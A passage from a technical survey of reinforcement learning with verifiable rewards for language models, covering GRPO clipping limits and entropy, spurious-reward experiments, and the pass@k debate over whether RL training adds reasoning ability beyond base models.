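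Larger rewards for rare correct answers can offset this narrowing. If the answer with probability 0.1 gets a reward of 2 and the other correct answer a reward of 1, positive-only training raises both logits by 0.15. Their ratio stays at three to one, while the wrong answer becomes less likely. With a reward of 3 for the rarer answer, the ratio starts to shrink.

In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) tested this idea on formal theorem proving, where a program can check every step of a proof. They found that GRPO mainly reinforced correct proofs that the model was already likely to produce, rather than rare ones. Adding a reward for unlikely correct proofs improved pass@k over a wide range of $k$. This reward addresses diversity more directly than AsymGRPO, which favours successes on hard prompts but weights all correct answers to the same prompt equally.

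Some experiments that reduce the weight on rewards cannot separate the two possibilities. For example, when Jin and colleagues dropped randomly chosen positive tokens, they removed mainly rewards on likely tokens, because a model samples those most often. The same applies to every method that scales down all rewards equally. Tang and colleagues did separate the two in token-level runs, where the effect of a reward on entropy reversed depending on the token's probability.

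GRPODropout (2026) takes the idea further by removing high-probability correct answers from training. Removing these answers alone may not keep training stable, since Zhang and colleagues' model still collapsed when they did so.

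## Separate clipping limits for increases and decreases in probability

Most algorithms in the GRPO family stop updating a token once its probability has moved too far from its value when the model generated the answer. This clipping has separate limits for rewards and penalties, so it can change their relative strength even when the advantages stay the same. It mostly affects unlikely tokens, where a reward raises entropy and a penalty lowers it.

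### Which updates each limit stops

Let $r$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated the answer. PPO and GRPO maximise, for each token,

$$\min\big(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\big),$$

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the two limits with the nearer limit. Both margins are usually 0.2, which puts the limits at 0.8 and 1.2.

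When the advantage is positive, the expression reduces to $A\min(r, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})$. With both $\varepsilon$ values at 0.2, the token's gradient is zero once its ratio $r$ passes 1.2. The lower limit has no effect, so a reward can still raise the probability of a token that has become less likely. When the advantage is negative, the expression reduces to $A\max(r, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}})$. The gradient is then zero once the ratio falls below 0.8, but a penalty can still lower the probability of a token that has become more likely, however large the increase.

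The table applies the usual limits to three tokens. The log-odds columns give the change in $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ that takes each token to its limit.

| Old probability | Upper limit | Rise in log-odds to reach it | Lower limit | Fall in log-odds to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.18 | 0.008 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.4 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | never reaches it | 0.72 | 1.25 |

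The upper limit restricts rare tokens in correct answers most. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops receiving a gradient once it has gained 0.002, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching its limit of 1.08. The lower limit also takes effect after a smaller change in probability for rare tokens, but it protects them from further penalties.

A token's probability can pass its limit in a single step, or because updates to other tokens changed the shared weights. The limits also move with every new batch. If a token starts at a probability of 0.01 and rises exactly to its upper limit in each batch, it needs 22 batches to pass 0.5 when the limit is 1.2 times its previous probability, and 16 when the limit is 1.28 times. In practice it would take longer, since the model rarely samples such a token.

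### Loosening the upper limit

The best-known change to clipping comes from *DAPO* (2025), a report by ByteDance and Tsinghua University on training Qwen2.5-32B for mathematics. In early GRPO runs, entropy dropped quickly and some groups contained nearly identical answers. Tokens clipped at the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2, which suggested that the limit mainly kept unlikely tokens from becoming more likely.

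The remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the upper margin to 0.28. It leaves the lower margin at 0.2 because, according to the report, widening it would let penalties push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero. Entropy stayed higher with Clip-Higher than without it. Training made 16 updates on each batch, so clipping could take effect many times.

The report's evidence on accuracy is weaker. The team added its techniques one at a time and measured accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Plain GRPO scored 30%, ignoring answers cut off by the length limit raised this to 36%, and adding Clip-Higher raised it to 38%. The complete recipe reached 50%. Later techniques may have worked better because Clip-Higher had preserved some variety, but adding techniques in sequence cannot test that.

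Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, varied only the upper margin when training Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 32.3% at a margin of 0.20, 34.9% at 0.22, 34.2% at 0.24, 40.6% at 0.26 and 39.7% at 0.28. They describe the effect of tuning as marginal because performance still levelled off late in training. But accuracy was about seven points higher at 0.28 than at 0.20, compared with a difference of two points in the original report.

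### Random rewards as a test of clipping

The terms "Clip-Higher" and "clip-high" are easy to confuse. Clip-Higher raises the upper limit, so fewer tokens lose their gradients. Park and colleagues use "clip-high" for clipping at that limit, which Clip-Higher reduces, and "clip-low" for clipping at the lower one.

In ordinary training, entropy can fall because of clipping or because the model learns which answers are correct, and the two effects are hard to separate. Park and colleagues isolated the effect of clipping by assigning rewards at random. A random advantage is unrelated to an answer's quality or probability, so its covariance with log-probability is zero, as is the expected update without clipping. To first order, any steady change in entropy must then come from clipping.

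For the natural policy gradient, their formula for that change is

$$\Delta H \approx \eta c\,\big[\,p_{\text{low}}(S_{\text{low}} - H) - p_{\text{high}}(S_{\text{high}} - H)\,\big].$$

Here $p_{\text{low}}$ and $p_{\text{high}}$ are the probabilities of sampling a token beyond each limit, and $S_{\text{low}}$ and $S_{\text{high}}$ are the average values of $-\log \pi$ for those tokens. The constant $c$ is positive and depends on the size of the advantages. Entropy $H$ is the average of $-\log \pi$ over all tokens, so each difference in the formula is positive when the tokens beyond that limit are rarer than average. In that case, clipping at the lower limit raises entropy, and clipping at the upper limit lowers it.

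Tokens whose ratios pass the limits usually have low probability, because language models are nearly certain of most tokens. Suppose the leading token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.985. Its ratio stays close to 1, but the total probability of the alternatives grows from 0.01 to 0.015, a ratio of 1.5. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the leading token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. Park and colleagues prove the direction of the two effects for positions where one token dominates strongly enough, after a single update on a sample of that token. When they started from a model with untrained weights, whose distribution was close to uniform, random rewards left entropy roughly constant.

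Results from training with random rewards agreed with the theory. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, tightening the upper limit lowered entropy and tightening the lower limit raised it. With both margins at 0.2, the upper limit had the stronger effect and entropy fell. Entropy also fell in Llama and OLMo models.

Two things may explain why the upper limit dominates when the margins are equal. First, a token needs a smaller change in log-probability to reach a ratio of 1.2 than to reach 0.8 (0.18 against 0.22). Second, the objective multiplies each token's gradient by its ratio, so clipping a token above 1.2 removes a gradient at least 1.5 times as large as clipping one below 0.8, if their advantages and unweighted gradients are the same size.

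The theory assumes free logits and plain gradient steps, so Park and colleagues also tested a real transformer with AdamW and correct rewards. They gave Qwen2.5-3B one update, copied the model and the optimiser's state, and made a second update from that copy with no limits, only the upper limit, only the lower limit, or both. In that single update, clipping at the upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 nats, and clipping at the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006. Training makes hundreds or thousands of updates.

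### Clipping with correct rewards

Experiments with random rewards show which way clipping moves entropy, but not how much clipping matters in useful training. When Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with correct rewards, removing the upper limit again raised entropy relative to the usual setting, but entropy still declined over the run. With random rewards and no upper limit, it had increased. The rewards themselves therefore contribute to the decline, as the covariance account predicts.

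They then tested whether clipping affects coverage. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three runs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percent. The averages are over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Limits | Average accuracy | Average pass@32 | AIME 2024, pass@32 | MATH500, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 1.2 | 38.0 ± 1.0 | 53.5 ± 2.7 | 26.3 ± 4.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| No upper limit | 38.2 ± 3.1 | 58.5 ± 2.6 | 38.2 ± 2.5 | 85.7 ± 11.3 |
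| No lower limit | 35.6 ± 1.8 | 50.2 ± 4.7 | 24.9 ± 7.0 | 80.0 ± 14.4 |

Removing the upper limit raised average pass@32 by five points and left average accuracy almost unchanged. On MATH500, though, the spread between runs was about ten times as large when either limit was missing, so at least one run in each group probably did much worse than the others. Higher coverage may come with less reliable training.

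Park and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with 15 combinations of margins. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, runs with higher entropy tended to have higher pass@32, but average accuracy had no clear relation to entropy.

Jin and colleagues made a similar comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with four updates per batch. Clip-Higher used DAPO's limits, Clip-Lower widened the lower margin to 0.28, Clip-Tighter narrowed it to 0.12, and Clip-Free had no limits. The accuracy and pass@64 columns show averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

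| Setting | Lower limit | Upper limit | Entropy (nats) | Accuracy (%) | Pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Clip-Higher | 0.80 | 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Clip-Lower | 0.72 | 1.20 | 0.016 | 43.9 | 67.8 |
| Clip-Tighter | 0.88 | 1.20 | 0.047 | 42.2 | 69.4 |
| Clip-Free | none | none | 0.067 | 45.0 | 72.0 |

All four changes moved entropy in the direction that Park and colleagues' analysis predicts. Clip-Higher had the largest effect, raising entropy above the starting level of 0.366 nats. Clip-Free had far lower entropy than Clip-Higher, although it placed no restriction on rewards. It also removed the lower limit, which protects unlikely tokens, and this probably explains much of the gap.

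Repeated updates on a batch can lower or raise entropy, depending on the clipping limits. With one update per batch, clipping has no effect, so all five settings are the same algorithm. Jin and colleagues' single-update GRPO run ended with an entropy of 0.118 nats. Four updates per batch took entropy well below that level with the usual limits and well above it with Clip-Higher.

Coverage was only loosely related to entropy. Clip-Tighter had more than twice the entropy of ordinary GRPO but lower accuracy and lower pass@64. Clip-Higher gained 2.5 points in pass@64 on mathematics, but its average pass@64 on the coding and instruction-following tests fell from 52.5% to 49.3%.

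### Why random rewards sometimes improve accuracy

Random rewards were already well known for improving a model's accuracy in maths. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each answer a reward of 1 with probability one half, regardless of its content. After 300 steps, accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1.

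The gains depended heavily on the model and the test. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards. On AIME 2025, which contains questions written after the models' training data ended, the flawed rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping. The upper limit restricts how much unlikely tokens can gain in probability but leaves likely tokens room to rise, so training amplifies what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, tends to use "code reasoning", writing Python as part of its solution without being able to run it. The share of its answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90% during training with flawed rewards.

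This habit matters because, before training, answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. At those rates, using code in every answer would raise accuracy by only 11.5 points, to 60.9%. The rest of the gain, about ten points, must come from improvement within the two kinds of answer, such as clearer formatting or fewer mistakes. Formatting could be a large part of it, since rewarding any answer that put its result in the required box raised accuracy by 13.8 points.

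Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the role of clipping in the gains from random rewards. They repeated the random-reward experiment several times with and without clipping, using the same model and training data. The model's MATH500 score often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. If these runs are representative, the gains do not require clipping.

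They also argue that clipping is too rare to matter, but this argument is less convincing than the experiment. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. With random rewards, however, the unclipped signal has no consistent direction and largely cancels over many updates, while a bias from clipping can accumulate. Cui and colleagues also changed entropy considerably by intervening on as little as 0.02% of tokens.

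Chen and colleagues, like Park and colleagues, found that entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. Chen and colleagues' analysis also identifies a second-order effect that remains without clipping. For a choice between two tokens, random updates lower entropy on average if the more likely token has a probability below 0.824, and raise it if the probability is higher. Random rewards therefore isolate the effect of clipping only when updates are small.

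Lower entropy does not explain the accuracy gains either. Llama and OLMo models lost entropy under random rewards without becoming more accurate, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B became more accurate in runs where entropy rose.

Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. They define damage as the reward signal that correct answers should have received but did not. In a group of $G$ answers with $n_c$ correct, the average damage is

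$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G},$$

which shrinks as a model gets beyond half of its answers right. This expression, however, is exactly the signal that correct answers would receive from accurate rewards. The average signal that remains is therefore zero for strong and weak models alike. The calculation can explain why a strong model's accuracy fluctuates less during training, but it gives no reason for accuracy to rise.

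Memorisation is another possible explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checking, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 when given the first 60% of each problem, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore tested the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards caused a rapid collapse.

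Chen and colleagues reject memorisation as the full explanation because a Llama model distilled from a stronger reasoning model also improved with random rewards, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. The Llama result is weak evidence, since they note that the models it derives from also show signs of having seen MATH500. The Qwen result is more informative because that model may also have seen the benchmark but did not improve, which suggests that contamination alone is not enough to produce a gain.

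*Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Prompts could matter a lot, because Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was very sensitive to them.

Whatever the cause of this effect, a rise in accuracy alone is poor evidence that this model learned from its mistakes. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, negative-only training raised pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 points, but random rewards raised accuracy by more on a subset of the same test, from a lower starting point. The difference in coverage between positive-only and negative-only training is harder to dismiss, because both runs used the same model and prompts.

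### When entropy grows too high

Loosening the upper limit can also raise entropy too much. In Wu and colleagues' DAPO runs on Qwen3-8B-Base, Clip-Higher prevented entropy collapse, but entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80. It remained high and unstable after step 100, while accuracy stopped improving.

The text became more uniform even as entropy stayed high. Early in training, the tokens at uncertain positions included many words such as "wait" and "perhaps". By step 80, "so" and "let" dominated. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a shift from exploring to following fixed templates, although word counts do not measure how many solution methods remained.

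When they separated entropy by the sign of the advantage, answers with negative advantages accounted for most of the growth. They blame GRPO's baseline, the group's mean reward, for penalising too many answers. Their remedy, Quantile Advantage Estimation (QAE), replaces the mean with a quantile of the group's rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, this quantile is always 0 or 1, and a parameter $K$ determines where it switches:

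$$b = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the share of correct answers is at most } 1-K, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With the default of $K = 0.4$, QAE rewards correct answers and ignores wrong ones when less than 60% of a group's answers are correct. Above 60%, it penalises wrong answers and ignores correct ones. The table compares the advantages for groups of eight answers.

| Correct answers out of 8 | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong | QAE, correct | QAE, wrong |
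|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +2.31 | 0 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0 | −2.31 |

QAE only rewards correct answers on hard prompts and only penalises wrong answers on easy ones. About 80% of answers received an advantage of zero in the reported runs.

Wu and colleagues claim to prove that this baseline gives the smallest possible change in entropy on hard prompts and the largest on easy ones. They insert $\pi_v(r_v - b)$ into the covariance formula, where $r_v$ is the reward for outcome $v$. But the formula requires advantages that average to zero, and the inserted values do not. Subtracting their average removes $b$, so the guarantee does not hold for exact gradients.

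The claimed effect still has the same direction as in Chung and colleagues' bandit experiments on low and high baselines. As in those experiments, QAE's effect on entropy probably comes from the small number of samples, and probably also from clipping. An answer with zero advantage has no gradient to clip, so only the upper limit can act on hard prompts and only the lower limit on easy ones.

In the experiments, QAE kept entropy steadier and mainly improved single-attempt accuracy. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 39.7% to 48.2% at pass@1 but only from 71.2% to 71.6% at pass@16. On AIME 2025, it gained 2.2 points at pass@1 and 1.3 at pass@16. Adding QAE to Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which restrain tokens by covariance, also raised most scores.

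When the two halves of QAE were tested separately with an upper margin of 0.28, dropping the penalties on hard prompts achieved nearly as much as the full method. With a margin of 0.20, dropping the rewards on easy prompts mattered more. Whether rewards or penalties do more harm can therefore depend on the clipping limits, even with the same model and data. This may be one reason why studies with different limits disagree about which of the two to restrain.

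A fixed margin cannot respond to such changes during a run. BAPO, a method from October 2025, adapts both limits during training to balance the contributions of positive and negative advantages. Jin and colleagues' entropy-guided schedule also adjusts the balance, but by changing the weight on rewards.

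## Comparing trained models with their base models by pass@k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether trained models can solve problems that their base models cannot. They gave both the same large number of attempts at each problem. With a few attempts, the trained models solved more problems, but with tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them.

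Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR helps a model find solutions it could already produce, and that the base model limits what the trained model can solve by reasoning. Later studies have found similar losses at large $k$ but disagree about what they mean. The 2026 survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* still calls the debate unresolved.

### Where the curves cross

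Most of the trained models were public releases from other groups.

| Task | Starting model | Training | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Llama-3.1-8B | SimpleRL-Zoo: GRPO on GSM8K and MATH | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC23 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-32B | Oat-Zero, DAPO | AIME 2024 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Code-R1, DeepCoder | LiveCodeBench; also HumanEval+ and MBPP+ for Code-R1 |
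| Visual reasoning | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO on geometry problems | MathVista, MathVision |

Yue and colleagues sampled 128 answers per problem on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva, and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC23. Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and generated answers at a temperature of 0.6.

On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at $k = 128$. The pattern also held for Oat-Zero and DAPO, two releases known for strong results on AIME 2024. Both started with a large lead over their base models, in one case nearly 30%, and lost it as $k$ grew. Results for programming and visual reasoning were similar.

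### From coverage to reasoning capacity

Yue and colleagues treat a problem as within a model's capacity if at least one of the model's $k$ answers is correct. They argue that if training added new abilities, the trained model should solve more problems than its base model at large $k$. It solved fewer, so they infer that training added no new abilities.

Lower total coverage after training does not by itself show that a model has learned to solve no new problems. A model that gains ten problems and loses thirty has lower coverage, but it can still solve ten that it couldn't before. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes this point. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) partly avoids the problem by checking whether previously unsolved problems become solvable with the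 same number of attempts.

Yue and colleagues compared some results problem by problem. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems before training and 19 afterwards, and all 19 were among the original 23. In a block of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved. These samples are small, but they support the claim that the trained model solves few problems its base model does not.

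Pass@k depends only on how often a model solves each problem, so a benchmark's true pass@k can fall only if the model solves some problems less often. On Minerva, training raised the success rate on many problems towards 100%, but it also increased the number of problems with a success rate of zero.

### Were the solutions already there?

Yue and colleagues also claim that the reasoning in the trained model's answers was already present in the base model. To test this, they sampled 16 responses to each of two AIME 2024 problems from Qwen2.5-7B and from its trained version, then measured the perplexity of the responses under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a low value means that the base model assigns the tokens high probability on average.

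The trained model's responses had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses. Training had therefore moved the model towards text that the base model was already likely to generate.

This test uses only two problems, but it would be too weak to rule out new reasoning even with more. Perplexity averages over all tokens, so one very unlikely step barely changes it. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million. The base model would almost never write this solution, but that token raises the solution's perplexity by only about 1.4%.

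*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), a study of the model's internal states, is consistent with the findings of Yue and colleagues. It reports that RLVR improves behaviour by shifting the output distribution, without changing how the model internally represents errors in arithmetic reasoning.

### Six algorithms and longer training

The public models differ in their data and training methods, so Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with each of six algorithms. They used 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH, with eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty, and held back 821 similar problems for testing. The table gives results in percent, and its first GRPO row is for step 150.

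| Training | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 73.5 | 96.6 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 96.4 |
| GRPO, step 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
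| GRPO, step 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Yue and colleagues emphasise how similar the algorithms are. They define a "sampling efficiency gap" as the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. It measures how far the trained model is from solving, on its first attempt, every problem the base model can solve in 256. Based on the figures in the table, the gap on the Omni-MATH test problems is between 41 and 45 points for all six algorithms.

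The table also qualifies their main finding. On MATH500, all six algorithms had slightly higher coverage than the base model, and on Omni-MATH three of them did. Most of these differences are only a few problems, so the shorter runs probably changed coverage very little.

The clear loss in coverage came with longer training. Between steps 150 and 450, the GRPO-trained model gained 3.2 points in pass@1 on the Omni-MATH test problems and lost 4.4 in pass@256. By the end, it solved about 43 fewer of the 821 problems than the base model. Coverage of the training problems fell less, from 67.2% to 64.3%.

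Chen and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 epochs. From epoch 5 to epoch 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. How much RLVR reduces coverage therefore depends partly on when training stops.

Two changes to training did not stop the base model from overtaking the trained one as $k$ grew. Raising the number of answers per prompt from 8 to 32 slightly improved the trained model's pass@k at large $k$. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This is surprising, because the penalty is meant to keep the model close to its starting point.

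### The contrast with distillation

Distillation trains a model on answers written by a stronger one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on long solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Yue and colleagues found that the distilled model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every $k$ they tested. They conclude that distillation can teach a model new reasoning patterns, whereas RLVR cannot.

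This is a useful check on the metric because it shows that training can raise coverage at large $k$. It is less fair as a comparison of methods, since the distilled and RLVR models were trained on different problems.

In a more closely matched comparison, *The Invisible Leash* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepMath-103K, using supervised fine-tuning for one model and DAPO for the other. With 256 attempts per problem, fine-tuning raised coverage on four of six benchmarks and left it unchanged on the other two, while DAPO lowered it on four. On Minerva, the base model solved 63.2% of problems, the fine-tuned model 66.9% and the DAPO model 55.2%. With one attempt per problem, the DAPO model solved more than the fine-tuned model, 40.8% compared with 36.0%.

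Fine-tuning and RLVR started from the same model and used the same problems, but fine-tuning gives the model more information. It provides complete solutions, including solutions to problems the model could not solve itself, while RLVR only scores the model's own answers as right or wrong.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A model can give the right answer without having solved the problem, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a 0.1% chance of being right, but 1,024 blind guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer. Models do not guess blindly, so the real risk could be higher or lower.

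Yue and colleagues anticipated this problem and checked by hand some of the reasoning on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems and produced at least one valid solution to 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25 and produced valid solutions to 23.

For AIME 2024, they removed the problems that Qwen2.5-7B occasionally answered correctly without any reasoning. On the remaining 18, the pass@k curves followed much the same pattern as before. The base model had valid reasoning on five of the six hard problems they could judge, and the trained model on four of six. Programming gives further support, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

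*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that guessing explains much of the base model's apparent advantage. Its measure, CoT-Pass@K, uses the usual pass@k estimator but counts an answer only if both the final result and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct.

Qwen2.5-32B was compared with its DAPO-trained version using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model and overtook it. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model kept a clear lead at every $k$ on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was especially large on AIME 2025, which is too recent to have been in the base model's training data.

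The other benchmarks gave less support. The difference was small on MATH-500 and AMC23, because the base model soon found correct solutions with valid reasoning. RLVR brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because Minerva contains many physics questions and free-form answers, while DAPO trained on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Their results therefore show a gain on two sets of 30 problems, for one pair of models.

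### The reliability of a model as judge

Wen and colleagues had too many chains of thought to check by hand, so they had another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judge each one several times. They reported results under three rules, which required at least one, most, or all of a chain's verdicts to be positive. They also checked some verdicts on difficult problems by hand.

The more attempts a model gets, the more likely a judge is to accept at least one faulty chain. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of faulty chains and a model produces 100 faulty chains with the right answer, the judge has an 87% chance of accepting at least one. Such errors would favour the model that guesses more, presumably the base model, so they cannot explain the trained model's lead.

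Wrongly rejecting valid solutions biases the comparison towards the trained model. A base model with one valid solution among 1,024 loses credit for the problem if the judge rejects that solution, whereas a trained model with fifty would keep its credit even if the judge rejected many of them. Accepting a solution only if every verdict is positive makes wrong rejections more common. The judge may also mistake terse reasoning for incomplete reasoning, which would further disadvantage the base model if it writes less fully.

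The two studies' findings are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Yue and colleagues showed that a 7-billion-parameter base model can solve some hard problems by valid reasoning. Wen and colleagues showed that a 32-billion-parameter base model gets many of its rare correct answers to AIME problems by faulty reasoning. Pass@k at large $k$ cannot distinguish correct answers reached by valid reasoning from those reached by faulty reasoning.

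### Why training might favour valid reasoning

Wen and colleagues also explain how a checker that sees only final answers could improve reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the share of responses with valid reasoning. Valid reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability $\alpha$, and faulty reasoning does so with a lower probability $\beta$. With large groups, the average GRPO advantages of the two kinds of response are

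$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \quad \text{and} \quad -\frac{p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Valid reasoning has a positive average advantage and faulty reasoning a negative one.

If $p_c$ is 0.2, $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the average advantage is +1.46 for responses with correct reasoning and −0.36 for those with faulty reasoning. But every response with a correct answer gets an advantage of +1.69, even if its reasoning is faulty. Training discourages faulty reasoning only because it usually leads to a wrong answer. On problems where a shortcut often works, training discourages faulty reasoning less or even encourages it, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

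In their own attempt to reproduce DAPO's training run, the share of correct answers with valid reasoning rose from the first steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of those answers still had flawed reasoning.

The theorem concerns the direction of training on a given prompt. It does not predict whether a trained model will solve new problems that its base model cannot solve even in many attempts.

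### Sampling temperature and the missing tail

To test whether a higher sampling temperature would restore some of the lost solutions, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. On AMC23, this took a temperature of 0.9 and raised entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower entropy explains only part of the loss.

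Top-p sampling could also exaggerate the loss. Yue and colleagues and *The Invisible Leash* both set it to 0.95, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95% and discards the rest. Software usually applies the temperature first, and a temperature of 0.6 makes likely tokens even more likely. If the model has two options at some position, the less likely one is then discarded if its original probability is below 14.6%.

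A fall from 16% to 14% would therefore make that option impossible to sample. Part of the measured loss may come from this cut-off rather than from solutions becoming rare. The entropy-matched test reduces this concern because the threshold is only 6.6% at a temperature of 0.9. Repeating the comparison without top-p sampling would remove the concern.

### Small test sets and finite k

The pass@k estimate is also less precise than it looks at the largest $k$ on each curve. Yue and colleagues sampled only that many answers per problem, so the last point is based on a single set of $k$ answers to each problem. On AIME, gaining or losing one rare correct answer moves that point by 3.3 percentage points.

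A model that fails every attempt at a problem may still be able to solve it. At 95% confidence, its success rate could be as high as 0.3% after 1,024 failures, or 0.04% after 8,192. A softmax gives every token some probability, so without top-p sampling a model has some chance of producing any answer. So "cannot solve" can only mean that the success rate is too low to observe with the chosen number of attempts.

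A trained model can solve problems that seemed beyond its base model without having learned any new kind of step, which affects what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the probability of completing a long chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the base model gets each right 40% of the time. It succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts, so 1,024 attempts would usually all fail. If training raises the success rate of each step to 80%, the model succeeds about once in nine attempts.

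### Counting gains and losses separately

*The Invisible Leash* avoids the problem of totals by sorting questions into four groups: solved by both models, solved only by the trained model (gained), solved only by the base model (lost), and solved by neither. The study used 4,096 or 8,192 attempts per question for most mathematics comparisons and 1,024 or 2,048 for most other tasks. The OLMo row covers only mathematics, with 256 attempts per question.

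| Trained model | Both solve | Gained | Lost | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

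Every model lost more questions than it gained, including the two versions of ProRL, a long training run designed to expand reasoning. But every model also gained some, which contradicts the strict claim that a base model solves everything its trained version can.

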